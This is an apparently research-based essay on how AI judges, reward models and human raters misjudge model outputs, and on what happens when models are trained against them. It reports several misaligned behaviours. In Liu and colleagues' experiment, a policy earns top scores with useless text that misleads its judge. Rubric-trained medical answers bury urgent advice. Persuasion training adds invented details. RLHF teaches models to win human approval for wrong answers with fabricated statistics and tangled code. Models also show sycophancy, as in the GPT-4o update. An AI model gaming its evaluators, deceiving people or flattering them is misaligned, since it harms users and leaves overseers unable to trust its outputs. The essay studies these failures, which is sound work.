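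The raters also differed among themselves. The agreement figures in the paper imply that, leaving out ties and split votes, all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs, but on more than half of the vagueness pairs. A judge that prefers specific answers to vague ones would therefore suit nearly everyone, while no fixed preference about length would.

Even if every reader voted for the same answer, that would not show that it helped them more. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, users' votes barely predicted which plan would help them. People might dislike a long answer and still learn more from it. So Bharadwaj and colleagues can show that reward models and LLM judges misjudge which answers raters choose, but not that readers are worse off as a result.

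Fiction is a partial exception, since readers' enjoyment is much of what a story is for. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt and others vote for the stories they like. These voters are closer to readers than to raters, because nobody pays them and they choose what to read. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and kept the pairs in which one had clearly won more votes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs.

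A judge that favoured longer stories here would agree with these readers, at least up to a point. Length-controlled scoring, which subtracts the advantage of longer texts, might therefore subtract something the readers wanted. But votes for long stories may also reflect effort or plot, and a reward model can again learn to reward length instead. The readers had only a moderate preference for longer stories, but when the researchers trained a small reward model without first balancing the lengths, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. On test pairs where length was no guide to the readers' choice, the model's agreement with them levelled off at 70%.

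### Wrong facts and rude answers

Overlooking false statements is a fault in a judge, not a difference in taste, because hardly any reader gains from being misled. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how heavily an LLM judge penalised factual errors and changes in style. They took the answers of the best-scoring model in their comparison, a small model that its developers had trained to please such judges, and made altered versions of the full set, each with one kind of change. GPT-4o mini then judged each version against the answers of an early GPT-4.

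| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The 63% penalty for shortening the answers was almost five times the penalty for making them wrong, even though GPT-4o mini had been told not to change or remove any factual claim when it shortened them. Some of that penalty may be justified, because text compressed as far as possible can be hard for people to read too. Only human readers could settle how much.

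The 13% penalty is harder to defend, because an answer that tells a patient a dangerous symptom is always harmless loses far more than 13% of its value. But the judge could only penalise errors it detected, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. Current judges have more factual knowledge and would probably detect more of the false facts, so the exact figures are out of date.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to score five criteria alongside the overall verdict. Across the models tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave much the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than the altered answers because each judge produced all its scores together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score instead of the other way round.

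Across eight leading models, the judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with public votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with results on two sets of tests that have known answers. The public's votes correlated somewhat better with the same tests, at 0.68 and 0.65. People voting on chatbot answers seem to reward things other than correctness, and the judge did so more.

### High marks for nonsense

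Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, noticed in August 2025 that GPT-5's literary prose often made little sense. He suspected that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent.

One part of that suspicion, that language models rate such text highly, is easy to test without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story from March 2026, describes how Heilig tested it. He started with three flat sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from several categories, including the body, film noir and technical jargon. GPT models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and he repeated the tests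 many times.

The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings. One of the most extreme passages, which also scored well, began, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, even when he switched on their reasoning features. Inserting nonsense into an argument also changed the models' ratings of the argument, raising some and lowering others.

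After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he saw GPT describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. The AFP story includes no response from OpenAI. If he is right, the change addressed particular phrases but not the underlying preference, which GPT-5.4 still showed.

AFP doesn't report the number of runs, the size of the differences or any human ratings of the same passages. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different, and readers have admired prose that they couldn't follow. The high mark for a passage with no recoverable meaning suggests a fault, but ranking a more ambitious version above the three flat sentences is not absurd, since they deserve few marks as literature. The finding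 about arguments is more worrying for an explanation of a blood test, because the inserted words should have either made no difference to the score or lowered it.

*What is Good?* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a different model. It tested how a DeepSeek model rated literary texts that had been damaged in various ways. The model's written reasoning emphasised intentional craft, layered depth and a distinctive voice. But simplifying the vocabulary lowered its scores only a little, while breaking up the sentence structure lowered them most, and a second model showed a similar pattern. Heilig's nonsense keeps the structure of literary sentences, although the words don't make sense together. If GPT models rate texts as DeepSeek's did, that structure may have raised the nonsense's scores more than the exotic words did. The DeepSeek model may also have recognised some of the original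 texts, which would complicate the comparison.

AI judges can predict readers' preferences in fiction to some extent. On Fein and colleagues' test, where guessing would score 50%, the best judge without special training was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agreed with Reddit readers on 73% of pairs. Small open models managed 56–60%, and reward models trained on the Reddit votes reached 78%. As in Heilig's test, reasoning did not help, and a version that wrote out its reasons before choosing agreed with readers less often, at 72%. Most models barely beat chance on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which relies on experts' judgments.

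The 78% figure was for stories written by people. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. They chose the story the reward model had rated best only 56.4% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 56.4% counts individual choices by crowd workers, while the 78% is based on the combined votes of a forum. Still, the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easier to tell apart than two popular stories from Reddit. The reward model had learned the differences between human stories, and these seem to have been a poor guide to the differences between a language model's stories.

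People's own ratings of AI fiction also depend on what they are asked. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) point out in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that people in controlled studies often rate AI works above human ones, although the same works can come across as generic and hollow. They argue that this is because language models systematically produce kitsch, which roughly means work that pleases immediately but has little depth. In their experiment, readers found AI stories kitschier than human ones, once the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by the word. An AI judge that prefers such stories may therefore agree with people's quick ratings but reward work they would think less of on reflection.

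### A judge's own prose

Judges may also favour a text because it resembles their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs above texts that people consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more often than would be expected by chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion. Self-preference is by definition a bias relative to human ratings, but again not necessarily relative to what readers gain from a text.

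Self-preference seems to come from the wording, since language models have rated identical stories lower under an AI byline than under a human one. A developer therefore can't remove it just by hiding who wrote each text.

Self-preference doesn't explain the results on length and jargon. GPT-4o wrote both versions in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, so as a judge it had no reason to favour either as its own. In the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to answers that it had compressed itself. Self-preference matters most when the model being trained is also the judge, as in DeepSeek-V4's training, because the model's existing stylistic habits then start with an advantage.

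### What AI reviewers leave out

The experiments so far look for things that AI judges overrate, but reviews of scientific papers show something that these judges neglect. Human reviewers have to understand a paper before they can assess it, so they are also its readers and can complain if it is hard to follow.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference had banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews, but Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a language model. This pairing means that differences between papers can't explain differences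 between the human and AI reviews.

Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviewers to name clarity as a strength of a paper, 58% more likely to name it as a weakness, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviewers were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. Their average score was also slightly higher, at 4.43 compared with 4.13. The study's abstract gives this difference as a full point, but the averages in its results are only 0.3 apart.

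The gap over clarity fits the idea that dense writing is harder for people to read than for language models. A person who has to read a paragraph three times is likely to mention it in their review, but a model doesn't have that experience. The gap may also have other causes. People who hand their reviewing to a chatbot may have cared less about the paper to begin with, or may have asked only for technical criticisms. GPT-4o, which sorted the comments into categories, may have treated the two kinds of review differently. Pangram also makes some mistakes. However, these reviews came from ordinary use and affected decisions about real papers.

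*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how particular features of writing change a paper's review scores, which reviews from ordinary use can't show. It had six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score different rewrites of the same papers. In one comparison, all six gave the confidently worded version higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence than the cautiously worded one.

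The evidence in the two versions was the same, so we don't need a panel of readers to establish that this is a bias. The differences in confidence came from rewriting, so they told a reviewer nothing about the strength of the results, as they might when careful scientists hedge shaky findings. The effect on any one paper was small, with overall ratings no more than one point apart in 85% of the pairs. Confident wording might sway human reviewers as well. Even so, a reader who relies on an author's hedges to know how far to trust a result is worse off with the version that scored higher.

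The other comparison was between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English. When the form had a separate mark for clarity, four of the six AI reviewers marked the native-sounding version slightly higher on it, so AI reviewers do detect differences in clarity when asked. The overall rating did not change. That is fair to scientists who write in a second language, but a model trained to write using those overall ratings would get no reward for the clearer English.

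## What happens when a model is trained on an AI judge's scores?

An AI judge that overrates long or confident text harms readers only when a developer uses it to change what a model writes. To find out whether this training makes the text worse, researchers need a separate evaluator that isn't used in the training. Most recent experiments use another AI judge, which is cheap enough to score the model at every stage, and only a few ask people to judge the text.

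### Small judges checked by a larger one

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment tracing the rise and fall of real quality, but with LLM judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it gives a score. The researchers used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models from Alibaba with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reason first by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

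The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the small judges' scores. As training went on, both the small judge and the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually reached the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, but their gold-standard scores fell with every size of judge. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias, such as constant generosity, shifts a judge's whole curve by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while another's fall. The policies must have moved towards text that the small judges increasingly overrated.

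The gold-standard score still fell with each of two common safeguards. In one test, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used the rubrics both during its own training and when scoring the policy. In another, the researchers added a penalty on KL divergence and tried four weights, from 0.001 to 0.1.

### High scores for useless answers

The judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem. The policies again earned almost the highest possible scores from the judge used in training, but their gold-standard scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

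A sudden improvement so late in training is suspicious, and the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The outputs were useless to the person asking. One prompt called for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The response contained no essay, yet gpt-oss-120b gave it a score of 9. The policy had learned to write text that misled the judge about the quality of its answers.

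The judges already had instructions to look for text designed to win a high score and to mark it as very poor. The researchers also rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still gave such text high scores.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which an LLM judge, in this case GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. However, another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, also by misleading the judge. These scores would place an 8-billion-parameter model with unusable answers among the best models available in 2025.

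This resembles adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent uses its knowledge of a measure to game it, but the policy didn't need any knowledge of its judge. Training would have reinforced any output that happened to mislead the judge into giving a high score, and any variation that misled it more reliably. Gao and colleagues had considered their models too weak for adversarial behaviour, but a fairly small model can apparently develop similar behaviour by trial and error.

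The experiment used no human raters, and the only human check was the researchers' own reading of about 100 outputs. Raters would have added little for those outputs, because a missing essay is clearly unhelpful. They would have added more for the judges that didn't reason, where the evidence of harm is that one language model's scores fell while another's rose. Newer judges may also be harder to mislead than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both from 2025.

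### Agreement on fixed examples did not predict the result

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues ran the usual check on their judges, measuring how well they agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of examples. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | What the policies' gold-standard scores did |
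|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell while the training judge's rose |
| The same with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell while the training judge's rose |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose with the training judge's |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose with the training judge's |
| 8 billion, reasoning, but without imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to keep up with the training judge's |

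The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, failed, while training on one with 85.9 produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated very highly. The two judges at about 86 differed by only a tenth of a point but had opposite results. The gold-standard judge's high ratings were also mistaken, so no figure in the table showed whether a person would get a usable answer.

The fixed set contained 738 examples, drawn from the same collection of ordinary model outputs as the judges' training data. None came from a policy that had moved, over hundreds of training steps, towards whatever the judge overrated. A judge can score those 738 examples almost perfectly and still be wrong by nine points about a kind of text the set doesn't include.

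Agreement was more useful for comparing judges that differed only in how long they reasoned. Three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens of reasoning on average, had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies scored higher with the gold-standard judge when the judge they were trained on reasoned for longer. So agreement can help a developer choose between similar judges, but it doesn't show how reliable a judge will remain once a policy is training against it.

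Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably made such a difference because the small judges picked up its weaknesses along with its strengths. If so, the gold-standard scores rose partly because the small judges and the gold-standard judge made the same mistakes. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges, also overrated the same outputs, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to many language models. Shared weaknesses are a problem for every experiment that checks one AI judge with another.

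### Rubrics for medical advice

A judge using a rubric answers specific questions, which ought to leave less room for error than giving a single overall score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores from either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked which rubric criteria the answers met.

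When judging the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. Of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited at each stage of training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Agreement on the untrained model's answers did identify the better judge here, but the nine-point difference gave little idea of how badly the weaker one would do during training.

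In about 18% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made. This error is especially bad for readers. If an explanation leaves out why a low anion gap is usually harmless, a judge that already has that information may not notice the omission, but a patient who doesn't know the reason can't supply it.

Using the stronger judge reduced these errors, but the panel's preference depended on whether it saw the rubrics. When it compared medical answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and from the untrained model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

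The rubrics' contents may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% was on whether claims were true or on things to avoid. It's much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could ramble or mislead. Training on such a list strongly rewards adding material and gives little reward for leaving any out, and the trained policy's answers became longer, with more claims and more incorrect ones. These are correlations, however, and the researchers did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

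*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and testing it on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which measure how much of the desired content an answer covers, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians to measure whether the response makes the right decision for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

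The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters, perhaps 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text. In another case, which called for an ambulance, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

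Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve their score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria in a weighted sum, as Gunjal and colleagues do. An answer can then miss the most important decision and make up the points with easier items. Before training, the researchers checked this by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about 1.0.

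They then grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, so the weighted sum had caused part of that loss. The rest could be because rubrics omit too many of the ways an answer can go wrong, which is the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour.

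Neither experiment had patients or doctors read the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. The untrained model also scored higher partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed rubrics asked for. A reader who wanted a thorough explanation might have found those answers not detailed enough, though someone with a feverish baby probably would not have. The evidence for harm is therefore fairly good for urgent questions and weaker for a question like Judith Miller's, which didn't require action that night.

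Outside medicine, the same paper reports that two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained policy's writing in nearly every comparison, and also preferred its dialogue. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, chose it in 90%. With a disagreement that large, the researchers' conclusion about whether the training had helped would depend on which judge they used.

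### When people grade the results

People did grade the results in an early experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, one of the models scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, then revised the essay in a separate role as its author. The models' weights never changed, so the optimisation took place entirely within the conversation.

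The researchers hired 23 native English speakers who had humanities degrees or taught humanities. Three of them graded each version of an essay, using the same written criteria as the judge, GPT-3.5, and nobody graded two versions from the same series of revisions. GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell towards the end.

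The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on the context the judge received. When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when judge and author received different numbers of earlier rounds. Using one model in both roles was therefore not enough to inflate the scores. This is mildly reassuring about systems such as DeepSeek-V4, where the policy also acts as judge. With GPT-4, the human scores lagged behind the judge's but rose in the later rounds, and Pan and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be less prone to the problem. However, later work by Liu and colleagues shows that a stronger judge can still fail badly once a policy's weights adapt to it.

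More recently, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, looked for ways to make language models write more like native speakers of 47 language varieties. They collected human ratings, trained a small judge on them, and used the judge to train Qwen3-4B on 3,000 prompts. Native speakers of ten of the languages preferred the trained model's answer 55.7% of the time and the original model's 35.2% of the time, and the rest were ties.

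The improvement was still smaller than the AI scores suggested. A second LLM judge, which had no part in training the policy, scored answers in the same ten languages:

| Average score out of 5 | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |
| Native speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |

The judge and the native speakers gave the original model nearly the same average score. After training, their averages were more than half a point apart, and the native speakers' had risen less than half as much as the judge's. As with GPT-3.5's essays, the judge's average scores were accurate at the start but not after optimisation. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges tend to favour a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. If they are right, training for longer could widen the gap, but they did not ask people to grade the model at different stages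 of training.

Two studies of creative writing also support training on AI judges' feedback. For *Writer-R1* (2026), four experts graded anonymous responses from models trained on rubrics. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version 0.741 and the 4-billion-parameter version 0.708, compared with 0.684 for the 32-billion-parameter LongWriter-Zero. The experts followed the same criteria as the LLM judges, so they might not have penalised faults the criteria left out. LongWriter-Zero also differs from the Writer-R1 models in more than its training rewards. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that two kinds of AI feedback improved 7-billion-parameter models, and that its automated scores aligned strongly with human judgments.

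The human evidence is thus more favourable than the AI judges' assessments of medical advice. The task may partly explain the difference, because an extra flourish does less harm in a story than an extra thousand words do in emergency medical advice. Training may also have stopped before these policies became over-optimised. But the human evidence all comes from raters, and the experts and essay graders among them had detailed criteria that readers don't normally have.

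### Simulated customers and voters

Developers who want a model's text to persuade people can use an AI judge as a stand-in for the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each character, it chose which of two products to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

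In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers kept the version that most of the audience chose and trained the model to imitate it. The other method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models usually won slightly more often than their untrained versions. In the best results for each task, they won about 56% of sales contests, 55% of elections and 58% of contests for likes.

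The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged their messages for failing to do so, and gives both results where the two training methods differed.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Campaign statements with unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
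| Social media posts with unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The largest increase, for Qwen's social media posts, was 189%, but that is about 32 more posts in every 1,024. Llama's posts, however, contained fewer unsupported figures after training.

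Some of the smaller changes may be noise. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's sales pitches three times, it flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, a wider range than the reported effect of training. The results also depended on the audience. When the audience was simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, misleading sales pitches again became more common on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not. Qwen wrote more misleading pitches even though its sales to the original audience barely rose, so the extra deception can't be explained just by better sales.

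The simulated buyers that judged the pitches predicted real people's choices quite well. Thirty-eight people compared pitches from Llama before and after training, and in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%) they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The figure for the simulated buyers was 55.9%. But neither figure measures whether a buyer would have been satisfied with the product. The participants chose between two pitches, and one with an invented detail would have looked better informed to them.

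## Is the problem smaller when the judges are human?

In El and Zou's experiment, real people chose the trained model's sales pitches about as often as the simulated customers did. If what persuades an AI judge also persuades people, replacing AI judges with human raters won't make the output much more useful to readers.

Even with human feedback, an AI model usually trains against a reward model, so it can exploit the mistakes of both the reward model and the raters.

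### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. Its models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, but both tasks have known answers, unlike the tasks in most studies of human feedback.

In the question-answering task, a model built on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which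 takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read.

In the programming task, another policy wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, people mostly tried two or three simple tests, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

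Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
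| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Someone who guessed would be wrong half the time, so people in the first row did worse than chance after training. The time limit probably explains many of the errors but not the increase, since it was the same before and after training. People didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

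Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and some included invented statistics. The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people gave up following the code and relied on their tests. One program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let people find the mistake easily.

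The researchers also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often, so the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The question-answering result may be less general because the policy may not have seen the passage. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as the policy's input. Without the passage, the policy would have had little chance of finding the right answer and a strong incentive to argue better for whatever answer it chose. However, training on true correctness did improve its accuracy, so it could still learn to answer better. The programming result doesn't have this problem.

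When Liu and colleagues' policy misled its AI judge, anyone could see that the essay was missing. Wen and colleagues' policies exploited weaknesses that people have too. This is worse for readers in one respect, because a reader, or a developer who checks a few samples by hand, is likely to miss the same errors the rater missed.

### Raters who like agreement

People also tend to reward answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is the habit of matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

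"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, using GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people had chosen. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

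In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained correction overall, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and didn't let the workers look anything up.

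Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In a simplified case, every answer that agrees with a user's false claim earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects it earns a reward lower by $\Delta$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy agrees before training and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the policy that maximises the usual training objective satisfies

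$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that agreed with 20% of false claims before training would agree with 65% of them afterwards. Real training stops short of this optimum, and real rewards vary within each group, but the formula shows why a bias that is hard to see in the ratings can be obvious in the model.

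If raters lean towards corrections instead, $\Delta$ is negative and the same training makes the policy less sycophantic. Both cases occur in practice. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made them less so. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

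Raters can't be the whole explanation, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. Models with only pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, while every version with post-training gave way more often.

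The effect was strongest when the user objected and named a different answer. Post-trained models then switched to that answer on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came with the original question. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most often after learning to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced the problem, whereas in the OLMo 2 family every stage made it worse. A model can therefore learn to give way before any judge, human or AI, has scored its output. The study measured only which letter a model chose in a multiple-choice test, so longer answers and larger commercial models may behave differently.

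Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. The harm is clear when a model abandons a correct fact, but harder to establish when the model is merely warm.

### When the readers themselves vote

The best-known case of sycophancy involved ratings from readers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

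The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't describe that main signal, so readers can't tell from its account whether AI judges or human raters had been resisting flattery.

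OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' verdict and released the update. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let more volunteers try some updates early, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the trial results are good. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

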